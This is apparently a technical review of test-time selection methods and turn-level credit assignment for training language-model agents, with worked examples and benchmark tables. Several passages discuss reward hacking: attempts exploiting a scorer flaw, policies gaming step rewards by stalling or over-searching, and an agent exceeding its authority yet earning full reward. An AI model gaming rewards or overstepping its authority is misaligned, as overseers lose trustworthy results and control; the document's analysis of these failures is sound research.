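Suppose an agent solves a task in 20% of attempts. Its tests pass every correct solution but also 10% of the wrong ones, so 28% of attempts pass and 71% of those are correct. If the developer keeps one of the passing attempts, they end up with a correct solution 52% of the time after four attempts and 71% of the time after 16. More attempts cannot raise this figure, even though at least one of the 16 is correct 97% of the time.

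More samples can also make results worse. Suppose 1% of attempts exploit a flaw in the scorer and get the highest score, while correct solutions score above all the remaining attempts. The same agent then gets a correct solution 57% of the time with four attempts, 83% with 14 and 37% with 100, because at least one of 100 attempts will probably exploit the flaw.

In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's success depends on the model that selects its actions. At each turn, a 9-billion-parameter agent proposed several terminal commands, and a selector picked one to run. Without selection, the agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks. With the same model as the selector, it solved 49.3% with four candidates and 51.0% with eight. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, as the selector, it solved 64.6% with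 four and 68.0% with eight. The small model evidently proposed useful commands that it could not recognize when selecting.

### Selecting among whole attempts

Whole-trajectory selection applies best-of-n directly to agents. The agent completes $n$ attempts, each in its own copy of the environment, and a scorer picks one. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent working on a user's computer has no such copies, because the user's machine is its only environment.

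Even with enough copies and a reliable scorer, each additional attempt helps less. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.5. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 agents for 12 hours each on 12 tasks, such as speeding up graphics-processor code and formalizing mathematical proofs. A program scored every submission. The best of 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement achieved with 100 agents.

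In one study, it was better to spend the budget on fewer, stronger attempts. Agents worked in teams of ten and shared notes on a forum, and the best team's result was selected. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On one proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. Each agent still needed its own sandbox.

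When the environment responds at random, the value of the winning attempt depends on how it is used. If the result is a file, such as a proof or a code patch, the developer can keep it however lucky the attempt was. But if the agent must repeat the winning actions in a live system, the environment may not respond as favorably again. In the earlier gamble example, the best of four attempts earns 1.94 on average in its own copy of the environment. Repeating the winner's action elsewhere earns only 0.95 on average, the same as the reference policy earns without selection.

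### Selecting one action at each turn

Turn-level selection needs only one environment. The agent proposes $n$ actions, a selector picks one, and only that action runs. Because the selector chooses before the environment responds, it cannot reward an action for a lucky outcome, but it has to estimate how useful an action will be many turns later.

Bhandari and colleagues work out how good this judgement must be. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, $Q_\pi$ and $V_\pi$ are the probabilities that the generator, the model that proposes actions, completes the task without further help. For candidates $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a selected action $a^*$, define

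$$\begin{aligned} g_n(s) &= \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i Q_\pi(s,a_i)\big] - V_\pi(s) \\ \varepsilon_n(s) &= \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i Q_\pi(s,a_i) - Q_\pi(s,a^*)\big] \end{aligned}$$

The first quantity is how much a perfect selector would gain over a single random action. The second is how much the actual selector loses by not always picking the best candidate. Bhandari and colleagues state their result with discounting. For a task of limited length without discounting, it becomes

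$$J(\pi_n) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_n}\left[\sum_t \big(g_n(s_t) - \varepsilon_n(s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $J$ is the success rate and $\pi_n$ is the policy with selection. Each term in the sum is the average advantage of the selected action, and the intermediate values cancel on average, as they did for tokens.

Selection therefore helps if the selector's average error, in the states that the guided agent reaches, is smaller than the possible gain. Suppose half of the generator's actions leave it with a 60% chance of success and the other half with 40%. A perfect selector raises the chance of success by 8.75 percentage points with four candidates and by 9.9 with eight, so doubling $n$ adds little. A selector that picks at random gains nothing, because its average error equals the possible gain.

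#### Results on Terminal-Bench

Bhandari and colleagues tested this on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, running each task four times. Qwen3.6-35B and the larger K2-Horizon-375B generated candidate commands, and two stronger models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, served as selectors. At every turn, the selector read the whole transcript and the candidates, but not the generator's reasoning, and chose the command it judged most likely to make progress. Two candidates gave results very similar to those without selection, so the main experiments used four and eight.

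The pass rates below average over the two selectors. The ranges cover the separate figures for each selector, and the last column counts the output tokens of both models:

| Generator | Candidates | Attempts that passed | Average turns | Output tokens, relative to no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 64.9 | 1 |
| | 4 | 52.8% | 40.4–40.5 | 5.2–5.7 |
| | 8 | 55.2% | 34.0–34.3 | 8.2–8.7 |
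| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 69.5 | 1 |
| | 4 | 77.9% | 41.0–41.2 | 3.6–3.9 |
| | 8 | 76.7% | 33.9–36.8 | 5.6–6.3 |

The pass rate rose by 3.4 to 7.7 points. For K2-Horizon, eight candidates did no better than four, although the 1.2-point difference could easily be chance. The two generators improved for different reasons. K2-Horizon almost stopped running out of context, which had ended 4.2% of its attempts. Qwen's share of wrong submissions fell from 44.9% to 34.6% with eight candidates. On a set of 36 hard tasks, both models also repeated failed commands in loops much less often.

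The selector's mistakes can still cause the agent to fail a task that the generator would have solved alone. One task asked for a report with values labelled source_a, source_b and source_c. Most of the eight candidates used these labels, but Kimi K3 chose one whose script shortened them to a, b and c, because that candidate also ran its script immediately. The agent later checked the report against the shortened labels, found no error and submitted it. The submission failed, although Qwen alone had passed this task in all four runs.

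The experiment shows that generators propose better actions than those they would run by default, but it does not show that the method is worth using in practice. In public evaluations with a different agent framework, Kimi K3 alone solves around 88% of the benchmark, more than any of the tested combinations. The paper's two figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 82% and 90%, are also higher. The selectors wrote 67,000 to 125,000 tokens per attempt, at least about as many as a generator needs for an entire attempt. The cost ratios also leave out input tokens, even though the selector rereads the transcript at every turn.

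#### A trained Q-function for web agents

A small trained network can replace the large selector. In *Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026), a vision-language model, which reads screenshots as well as text, proposed three actions at each step. A small Q-function scored them, and the agent executed the highest-scoring one. The Q-function learned from 9,060 to 17,250 recorded episodes for each model, while the vision-language model stayed unchanged.

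They tested the method on 590 WebVoyager tasks, which take place on live websites that nobody can copy or reset:

| Model | One proposed action | Random choice of three | Q-function's choice of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

The random choices are an important control. Asking for three actions made the average proposal worse for the two stronger models, probably because the second and third actions were worse than the first. The Q-function had to make up this loss before it could improve the results. It added 15 to 18 points over a random choice for every model.

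A selector cannot pick an action that the model never proposes. Biré and colleagues examined a flight search that the 7-billion-parameter model always failed and GPT-4.1 always completed. They identified the smaller model's proposals as the main bottleneck.

### Trying out attempts in a simulator

Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, compare whole attempts without copying the environment or executing the losing attempts. They consider systems such as a shared company workspace, where one attempt might delete a file that another attempt needs to read. Their method works as follows:

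1. The agent proposes an action, which nobody executes.
2. A simulator looks up relevant facts in the live environment, using up to six read-only queries. It can also run Python code to compute exact results.
3. The simulator predicts the environment's reply, and the agent continues from that reply to the end of the task.
4. After $n$ simulated attempts, the agent judges which one is most likely to succeed.
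5. The system evaluates the chosen attempt in the real environment.

Earlier simulators usually received a fixed summary of the environment. Li, Inan and colleagues prove that choosing each query after seeing the previous answer can require far fewer queries than choosing them all in advance. For example, a customer record may point to an account, which points to a policy, which points to an exception. If each of four steps has ten possible continuations, five queries are enough when chosen one at a time, but nearly 10,000 are needed in advance to be almost certain of the answer.

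They used the same language model as agent, simulator and judge. These are the real success rates with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Task | 1 simulated attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 66.7% | 79.0% | 89.5% |
| Hardest app tasks (AppWorld) | 33.3% | 45.0% | 63.6% |
| Office tasks across three apps (OfficeBench) | 12.5% | 17.9% | 23.2% |

Averaged over all tasks and three models, success rose from 48.2% with one simulated attempt to 67.0% with 16. With a simulator that predicted each reply in a single step from a fixed prompt, success rose from only 13.2% to 22.8%. Most of the gap between the two simulators existed with one attempt, when there were no others to choose from, so it came from the accuracy of the simulation. With Qwen3.5-35B, the method also beat a model trained specifically to simulate environments by 12.4 points on average.

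Small errors can spoil long simulated attempts. A simulator that predicts each reply correctly 98% of the time gets every reply right in only 67% of 20-reply attempts. Combining four simulator predictions for each reply narrowed the gap with the results of selection in the real environment, but did not close it. The method also needs read-only access to everything that determines a reply, which a database can provide but a human customer cannot.

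### How drift accumulates over turns

Best-of-4 sampling over whole trajectories shifts the policy's distribution of trajectories by a KL divergence of at most 0.64 nats, however long the task is. When the agent instead selects among four actions at every turn, the same limit applies to each turn. By the chain rule, these divergences add up, so the limit for 50 turns is about 32 nats. Whole-trajectory selection would need roughly 180 trillion attempts to have a limit that high.

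Suppose a shorter task requires the right choice at each of ten turns, and the agent makes each choice correctly half the time. It succeeds in one attempt out of 1,024. With a perfect selector, best-of-4 over whole attempts succeeds 0.4% of the time, while best-of-4 at each turn makes the right choice 15 times out of 16 and succeeds 52% of the time. Both methods generate 40 actions if every attempt runs to the end. Turn-level selection moves 4.6 nats from the reference policy, which is less than its limit of 6.4 but far more than whole-trajectory selection can move.

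The same numbers apply if the ten choices lead to something harmful that the selector mistakenly rates highly. Best-of-4 over whole attempts can make any trajectory at most four times as likely, whereas selecting at each turn can multiply its probability by up to four every turn. These numbers don't show how well a limit on KL divergence guards against harm.

Selection can also shorten a task, which lowers the total drift. K2-Horizon with Kimi K3 took an average of 41 turns with four candidates and 34 with eight, so the limits on total drift are 26 and 41 nats. The actual drift is smaller whenever several candidates are effectively the same command. For selection in a simulator, the limit of 0.64 nats applies only inside the simulator, because wrong predictions can lead the agent to actions it would not have taken in the real environment.

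### Having a correct attempt and picking it

The share of tasks with at least one correct attempt among $n$ is called pass@n. A system that returns one of its attempts succeeds at a rate of

$$\text{pass@}n \times \Pr(\text{picks a correct attempt} \mid \text{at least one exists})$$

Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026), in *TRACE*, studied this gap for agents that research questions by searching documents or the web. Their selector is a small network that reads the evidence behind each answer and links attempts that consulted the same document. The table averages results over three benchmarks and two agents, and the last column follows from the second and third:

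| Attempts | At least one correct | Learned selector | Majority vote | Correct attempts found by the learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.2% | 67.8% | 65.5% | 94% |
| 4 | 80.1% | 71.5% | 69.7% | 89% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 75.3% | 73.8% | 87% |
| 16 | 90.9% | 78.6% | 75.5% | 86% |

The last column shows how often the selector picked a correct attempt when there was at least one. As the number of attempts grew, more tasks had correct answers, but the selector missed more of them. Without the links between attempts, its accuracy with 16 attempts fell from 78.6% to 72.7%, so evidence from one attempt helps in judging another.

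A more basic limit of majority voting is that it selects the most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose an agent gives the correct answer 20% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time, and another 30% of the time. With enough attempts, the vote will almost certainly select the wrong answer that appears 50% of the time, even though at least one attempt will almost certainly be correct.

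In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026), GLM-4.7-Flash correctly answered 27% of questions on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, with one attempt. With eight attempts, at least one was correct for 59% of questions (pass@8). Majority voting scored 33%, and choosing the attempt with the highest self-reported confidence scored 51%. Lee and colleagues also had another agent search the eight transcripts and write a new answer, which scored 56%. Across their six benchmarks, this step added 5.7% to the cost of the attempts. With a stronger model merging the attempts, accuracy on a related benchmark exceeded pass@8, which is possible because merging can combine partial findings from several attempts. The merged answer need not match any of the attempts, so the KL bound for best-of-n no longer applies.

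*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Sampling four attempts instead of one raised pass@n by roughly 50% on average, but every selection method tested fell short of pass@n. In some cases, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew.

They also report that GPT-5 generally judged other models' attempts less well than those models judged their own, perhaps because models find their own reasoning easier to follow. This seems to conflict with the large gains from stronger selectors on terminal tasks. The measure they used for self-judgement may partly explain the conflict, because it averages over correct attempts only. A judge that approved everything would get a perfect score, so a stricter judge can score lower even if it is at least as good at choosing between attempts.

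### Comparing the levels at equal cost

Kang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison between turn-level and whole-trajectory selection. They trained a selector for each of three agents on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons of pairs of actions. The table gives success rates on TerminalBench-Lite:

| | 4B agent | 9B agent | 27B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 38.8% | 50.0% | 71.1% |
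| Best of 3 attempts, untrained selector | 34.7% | 55.1% | 73.5% |
| Best of 8 actions per turn, untrained selector | 41.5% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| Best of 8 actions per turn, trained selector | 43.9% | 57.1% | 76.2% |
| Both levels, trained selector for actions | 46.9% | 66.3% | 80.6% |

With the 9-billion-parameter agent, the trained turn-level selector matched best-of-5 over whole attempts while using about a third as many tokens. Combining the selector with best-of-3 reached 66.3%, compared with 59.2% for best-of-7 over whole attempts, and again used fewer tokens.

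These results favour selecting at both levels, but they do not show which level is better. The selector for actions was trained on 117,000 comparisons made by GPT-5.6 Sol, while the selector for whole attempts was not. When neither selector had extra training, the two methods scored within half a point of each other for the larger agents. With the smallest agent, choosing among three attempts was worse than making only one. The token count also excludes training the selector and running extra environments.

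Judging actions may become harder as a task goes on. On held-out tasks, the trained 9-billion-parameter selector agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about the best candidate 68% of the time in the first four turns and 54% between turns 17 and 32. About two thirds of its clear errors were about what a command would do or whether it could run. A selector for whole attempts has the advantage of seeing what each command did.

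A fair test would use the same generator at both levels and train both selectors equally well. It would set a total budget for input tokens, output tokens and environment copies, then choose the best $n$ for each method within that budget. The tasks should vary in length and in how randomly the environment responds, and the environment should allow saved copies so that both methods can run.

Researchers could also use saved copies to find out why one method wins. At a sample of turns, they could execute each candidate action in its own copy and let the generator finish the task several times from there. The success rates would provide estimates of $g_n$ and $\varepsilon_n$, which would show whether good actions were rarely proposed or were proposed but not recognized. If $\varepsilon_n$ grew during long tasks while judgements of finished attempts stayed accurate, it would be better to use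 the budget on whole attempts.

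## Whether one reward at the end can train many decisions

Many long tasks give their only reward after the last action. A travel-planning agent may make 50 decisions before a checker reports whether the itinerary fits the budget. The agent sees its current situation at every turn, but the final reward does not show which decisions helped. The training algorithm has to estimate this by comparing many attempts, and longer tasks require more attempts.

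### How the number of attempts grows with length

Suppose the return is the sum of $H$ independent contributions, one per decision, each with variance $\sigma^2$. At one decision the agent can take either of two actions, and one of them is better by $\delta$. To find out which, a developer runs $n$ attempts, uses each action in half of them and compares the average returns. Each return has variance $H\sigma^2$, so the difference between the two averages has variance $4H\sigma^2/n$. For $\delta$ to be twice the standard deviation of this difference, the developer needs

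$$n = \frac{16\,H\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, this is 64 attempts for a task with one decision and 3,200 for a task with 50. If each decision earned its own reward that reflected its whole effect, the developer could ignore the other decisions' contributions, and 64 attempts would be enough for a task of any length.

The same attempts can be used to evaluate all 50 decisions, but each attempt is also 50 times as long, so the number of actions rises from 64 to 160,000.

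A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, however long the task is, so length makes learning harder by reducing $\delta$, the effect of one decision on the success rate. Suppose learning all the right choices would raise the success rate from 25% to 75%. Each decision contributes 5 percentage points on average if there are ten decisions and 1 point if there are 50. Detecting the effect of an average decision takes 1,600 attempts in the shorter task and 40,000 in the longer one, so the number of attempts grows with $H^2$.

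### Information per token

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, 2025) estimates how much information a model can learn from each token in training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and each token provides about 3 bits for most of the process. A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit per attempt. Based on published figures for DeepSeek-R1, Ord assumes that an attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes at least 10,000 tokens, so the reward provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For engineering tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million output tokens, so the reward provides less than one bit per million tokens.

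A binary reward provides its maximum of 1 bit only when the success rate is 50%. At 10%, it provides 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% only 0.08.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord lists several reasons they may matter less than they seem to. Scores for partial success can provide more than one bit. Knowing whether a task succeeded is also usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Ord guesses that the drawback is narrowness, with reinforcement learning making models very good at the tasks they train on but teaching them little else.

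The same reasoning shows why we can't tell from one failure which turn was the mistake. Finding one bad turn among 50 takes $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits, so even a perfectly designed experiment needs at least six pass/fail results.

### One score for every token

Training on single responses usually gives every token the same credit, as GRPO does. This works on average because a token that has no effect on the result appears in good and bad responses alike, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out. Sampling many responses also takes little compute. *From Reasoning to Agentic* calls this equal credit a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories. It says easy maths problems take about 500 tokens, while agents' tasks take 10 to more than 100 turns and often over 100,000 tokens in total.

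An agent with 50 turns might query the wrong database at turn 3 in half of its attempts and do everything else correctly. In a group of eight attempts, four might then succeed and four fail. GRPO gives every turn of the successful attempts an advantage of +1 and every turn of the failed ones −1. Of the 400 turns, only the eight at turn 3 carry information about the mistake. The other 392 add noise, and in each failed attempt, training makes 49 sensible actions less likely along with the wrong query. These errors cancel out over enough attempts, but each attempt may take minutes or hours.

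Longer tasks also produce more groups with no signal. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCAP* that GRPO's outcome advantage is zero whenever all attempts in a group get the same score. Suppose an agent makes one choice per turn, gets each choice right 95% of the time, and succeeds only if every choice is correct. With five turns and groups of eight attempts, all eight get the same result in 13% of groups. With 50 turns, only 7.7% of attempts succeed, and all eight fail in 53% of groups.

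### Learned value functions

The classical remedy is to learn a value function and give each action credit for the change in value that follows it. Temporal-difference learning does this as follows:

1. The agent acts in state $s_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ (usually zero) and reaches state $s_{t+1}$.
2. The learner computes the temporal-difference error, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$.
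3. It moves $V(s_t)$ a small distance in the direction of the error.
4. It makes the action more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In the database example, an accurate value function is 0.5 before turn 3, 1 after the right query, and 0 after the wrong one. The error is therefore +0.5 or −0.5 at turn 3 and zero at every other turn, which removes the noise from the 392 irrelevant turns.

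But the value function must itself learn from final rewards. If all values start at zero, the first success changes only the value of the last state, the next success can change the value of the state before it, and so on back through the task. PPO speeds this up by mixing in the actual final reward, which adds noise. In Ahmadian and colleagues' tests on single responses, doing so was worth the added noise.

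### Process reward models

A process reward model grades individual steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared three ways of training a reward model on the same solutions to maths problems. The training signal was a label for every step, a single label per solution from the same grader, or a check of the final answer alone. The paper reports that step labels gave the best results at every amount of data when the reward model chose among 500 solutions. Checking final answers did worst, partly because some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The experiment only tested selection among finished solutions, so it does not show how a policy would behave if it were trained against the step grades.

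Zhong and colleagues use step grades to train agents. After each turn, a language model that stays fixed throughout training judges whether the agent made progress, used what it already knew, and complied with the task's requirements. Progress is worth +0.5, good use of information +0.3, and a serious error on either count −0.6. If both grades are positive, only the larger one counts. Violating a core requirement caps the turn's total at −0.9.

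In one example, an agent has to remove a song from every playlist. It deletes the song from one but overlooks another playlist it has already seen. The turn gets +0.5 for progress and −0.6 for misusing information, a total of −0.1. The method centres these credits within each group of attempts, then adds them to GRPO's advantage.

Averaged over three agent benchmarks, this method scored 50.4 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 65.1 with a 9-billion-parameter one. These scores are 4.1 and 9.9 points above GRPO's, and 5.9 and 5.4 points above those of the best other process-reward method. With the smaller model, that other method scored 1.8 points below GRPO, so grading individual steps can also make training worse.

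### Credit from changes in the chance of success

Tao, Peng and colleagues avoid both a learned value function and a judge by using the correct answer, which is available during training. Their method shares the name TRACE with the answer selector of Zhou, Xiong and Tan but is unrelated to it. As Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe in *TRACE: Turn-Level Reward Assignment via Credit Estimation*, it works in four steps:

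1. Divide the attempt at each tool call.
2. At each division $k$, have a frozen copy of the starting model compute the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, given the transcript so far. Let $d_k$ be the negative of this number plus a small constant. It measures how far the transcript is from making the answer predictable.
3. Give the next tool call the credit $\log(d_k/d_{k+1})$.
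4. Average this credit over the next few turns, so that a search gets some credit for a useful page the agent opens later, and add the result to GRPO's advantage.

Reducing $d$ from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a credit of 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 gives only 0.02. Before the averaging in step 4, the credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $T$ is the number of tool calls. The total depends only on the values of $d$ at the beginning and end of the transcript, so the agent cannot increase it by adding useless turns.

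The search agents were trained on synthetic questions and tested on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. A 4-billion-parameter model answered 35.6% of questions correctly with this method, compared with 30.0% under GRPO. Using the raw change in log-probability instead of the log-ratio reached only 32.4%, so the log-ratio accounts for part of the gain. Most of these comparisons are based on single training runs. The method also needs a short correct answer, whereas a programming task may have many acceptable patches.

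Li (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, estimates the chance of success without such an answer. During training, the method retrieves a written description of a relevant skill, such as the subgoals for heating food. For each turn, the model computes the probability of the action it took with and without this description in its context. An action that the description makes more likely counts as evidence of eventual success. With $e_k$ as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, the running estimate $B_k$ is

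$$\log\frac{B_k}{1-B_k} = \log\frac{B_0}{1-B_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma^{k-j}e_j$$

Here $B_0$ is the share of successful attempts in the group, and $\gamma = 0.95$ gives older evidence slightly less weight. The credit for a turn depends on the change $B_k - B_{k-1}$, with its sign reversed in failed attempts. One unit of new evidence raises an estimate from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%, so a turn gets little credit for confirming what earlier turns showed. The credit scales GRPO's advantage up or down within fixed limits, without changing its sign.

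On the household tasks of ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 89.1% of the time, compared with 81.2% under GRPO and 88.4% under the best competing method. Using $e_k$ directly instead of the change in the estimate lowered the success rate to 82.8%. But the rate also varied with $\gamma$ in no clear pattern, from 87.5% at $\gamma = 1$ to 82.0% at 0.9 and 85.2% at 0.8. If this variation reflects random differences between runs, the 0.7-point lead over the best competing method is little evidence of a real improvement.

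### Comparing actions from the same or similar states

The most direct way to measure an action's effect is to try a different action from the same state, as REFUEL does. *From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that the average difference in reward between the two branches is an unbiased estimate of the effect if both start from the same complete state and then follow the same policy.

Restoring the transcript is not enough to identify the better action. Suppose a website has two versions, and the recorded agents always pressed a button that worked on the version they saw. Every attempt succeeded, and the log does not include the version. The left button might work on both versions and the right button on only one, or the reverse. Either case would produce the same log, so no method can tell from it which button is better.

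Saved states are often unavailable, so some methods look for matching situations across ordinary attempts. GiGPO, for example, compares actions taken from identical states. Tao and colleagues and the Self-Credit paper report a total of four comparisons between GiGPO and GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus, and GiGPO did better in only one. Attempts at open-ended tasks may rarely reach identical states.

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, accept looser matches:

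1. Whenever the agent compacts its context into a summary, it cites the earlier turns that mattered.
2. The method matches cited turns across attempts at the same question. Two searches match if they return largely the same documents.
3. In successful attempts, cited turns get extra credit. The bonus is larger if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a matching turn, and it disappears if a failed attempt cites one too.
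4. In failed attempts, turns that at least two failures and no successes cite get a larger penalty, which becomes weaker as training goes on.

This compares similar actions whose situations may differ, so an action can still get credit just for occurring alongside useful ones. To test whether the citations matter, Yin and colleagues replaced them with random ones. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 47.0% to 38.6% with a 32-billion-parameter model and from 40.6% to 32.5% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Part of the lead over GRPO comes from the summaries, because a method that used summaries but spread credit evenly also beat GRPO, by about 4 points. The test set had only 83 questions, so each question is worth 1.2 points.

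The table gives the percentage of tasks solved under each turn-level method, under GRPO and under the best other training method in the same paper:

| Method | Benchmark | Model size | GRPO | Best other method | Turn-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE (July) | BrowseComp-Plus | 4B | 30.0 | 30.0 (GRPO) | 35.6 |
| | | 30B | 36.4 | 39.7 | 42.6 |
| Self-Credit (October) | BrowseComp-Plus | 8B | 27.7 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
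| | | 32B | 33.3 | 41.4 | 47.0 |
| AgentOPSD (November) | ALFWorld | 3B | 75.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| | | 7B | 81.2 | 88.4 | 89.1 |

Scores from different papers are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. For instance, Yin and colleagues trained on 747 BrowseComp-Plus questions, while Tao and colleagues trained on synthetic questions.

### Step rewards as a new target to exploit

All three methods learned more from the same final rewards than GRPO did. The argument against step rewards is that a policy will learn to earn them whether or not they lead to success. When Yin and colleagues removed the extra penalties for failed attempts, their 8-billion-parameter model searched too much and did not learn to settle on an answer, probably because its training favored earning the bonus for cited turns. Its accuracy fell to 26.5%, below GRPO's 27.7%. Tao and colleagues found that accuracy dropped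 from 35.6% to 31.1% when they gave turn rewards too much weight, and to 28.9% when they spread credit over too many turns.

Some step rewards are easier to exploit than others. Suppose a coding agent has nearly finished a fix and has a 90% chance of success. If the reward for each turn is the current chance of success, which is a Q-value, the agent can stall and collect another 0.9 every time it reruns the tests. If the reward is the change in that chance, rerunning the tests earns nothing. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove more generally, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, that the advantage function of any fixed policy is a valid step reward, because a new policy's advantages add up on average to its improvement over the fixed one. Using Q-functions instead can lead to worse policies. The guarantee requires exact advantages, which the methods above only approximate.

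Another safeguard is to move the final reward to earlier steps without changing its total. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides a response's score among its tokens according to the reward model's attention weight on each. The shares add up to the original score, so even a bad division leaves the best policy unchanged. Training became faster and more stable, but the method does not correct errors in the original score.

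Final rewards give the agent fewer ways to cheat, because it gains nothing from steps that merely look good. They also let it find methods that no grader expected. But a final reward can be wrong, as when a test passes faulty code. It also usually does not depend on how the agent got its result, so an agent that exceeds its authority but produces the right file still gets full reward. A step grader that checks compliance can penalize this, which is a reason to use one even if it does not speed up learning. The disagreement over which to use depends largely on whether the step grader's mistakes are easier to exploit than those of the final check.

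### When a final reward is enough

In theory, a learner can often recover the step rewards from the totals. Suppose each attempt has two steps. Attempts with steps A and B earn 1, those with B and C earn 0, and those with A and C earn 1. Then A must be worth 1, and B and C must be worth 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) builds algorithms on this idea, using least squares to handle noise. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) shows that even one good-or-bad label per attempt can be enough if the labels follow a known type of formula.

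Jia and colleagues extend this to general reward functions for learning from recorded attempts. They choose the step rewards $\hat r$ that best reproduce the observed totals $R$:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

Any method that needs step rewards can then use $\hat r$. They prove that final rewards are no harder to learn from than step rewards, up to a factor polynomial in the horizon, provided the data cover the states and actions that a good policy would visit. They infer that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from the algorithms in use.

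Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how many attempts are needed when only the total reward is visible. If a task has $H$ steps and each earns between 0 and 1, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best total takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. The known lower bound when each step's reward is visible is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. If that bound is achievable, a 50-step task needs about 50 times as many attempts with only the total, ignoring constants. Their hardest example has only two actions and no randomness in its transitions, so the extra attempts are needed entirely because many rewards are combined into one number.

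This result has two important limits, the first of which concerns the state. Step rewards can be recovered when the same steps recur in different combinations. But when the state is the full transcript, covering the states is as hard as covering whole trajectories. The equivalence between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but it may only mean that both need an enormous amount of data.

The other limit applies to tasks where every step must be correct. Suppose recorded agents chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and only one sequence works. About one attempt in a million succeeds, and all the others earn 0, whether they contain one mistake or 20. If each correct step earned a reward, a single attempt would reveal the whole solution, because a wrong action at any step means the other was right. Ren and Xie prove that learning from final labels can require on the order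 of $2^H$ attempts in such tasks with $H$ steps. Language-model agents need fewer attempts because they start from a pretrained model that sometimes succeeds.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect their own data. It also finds that final rewards are enough if a fixed collection of data could cover all the policies under consideration. But a final reward can be uninformative even in a short task. The paper constructs a two-step task in which learning from final rewards takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards as the reward function becomes more complex.

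*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that a verifier learning to check a chain of reasoning with $n$ steps needs $n/\ln n$ times as many examples with final labels as with step labels. It reports that step labels required 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps, as the formula predicts. For 100 steps, the predicted ratio is 21.7. This agrees with the result of Jia and colleagues, which allows polynomial differences.

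Final rewards can also teach a verifier to check steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a verifier's written reasoning must contain information about individual steps if the verifier predicts outcomes accurately, the outcome is hard to guess without checking the steps, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. The second condition can fail if, for example, wrong solutions tend to be longer, because the verifier can then learn to judge length instead.

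### Separating the cost of delay from the quality of the credit

None of the 2026 experiments isolates the effect of length, though Li's comes closest. Across ALFWorld's six types of task, GRPO's success rate fell by 2.9 percentage points for each additional turn that successful attempts needed, compared with 0.5 for AgentOPSD. But tasks that need more turns may also be harder in other ways.

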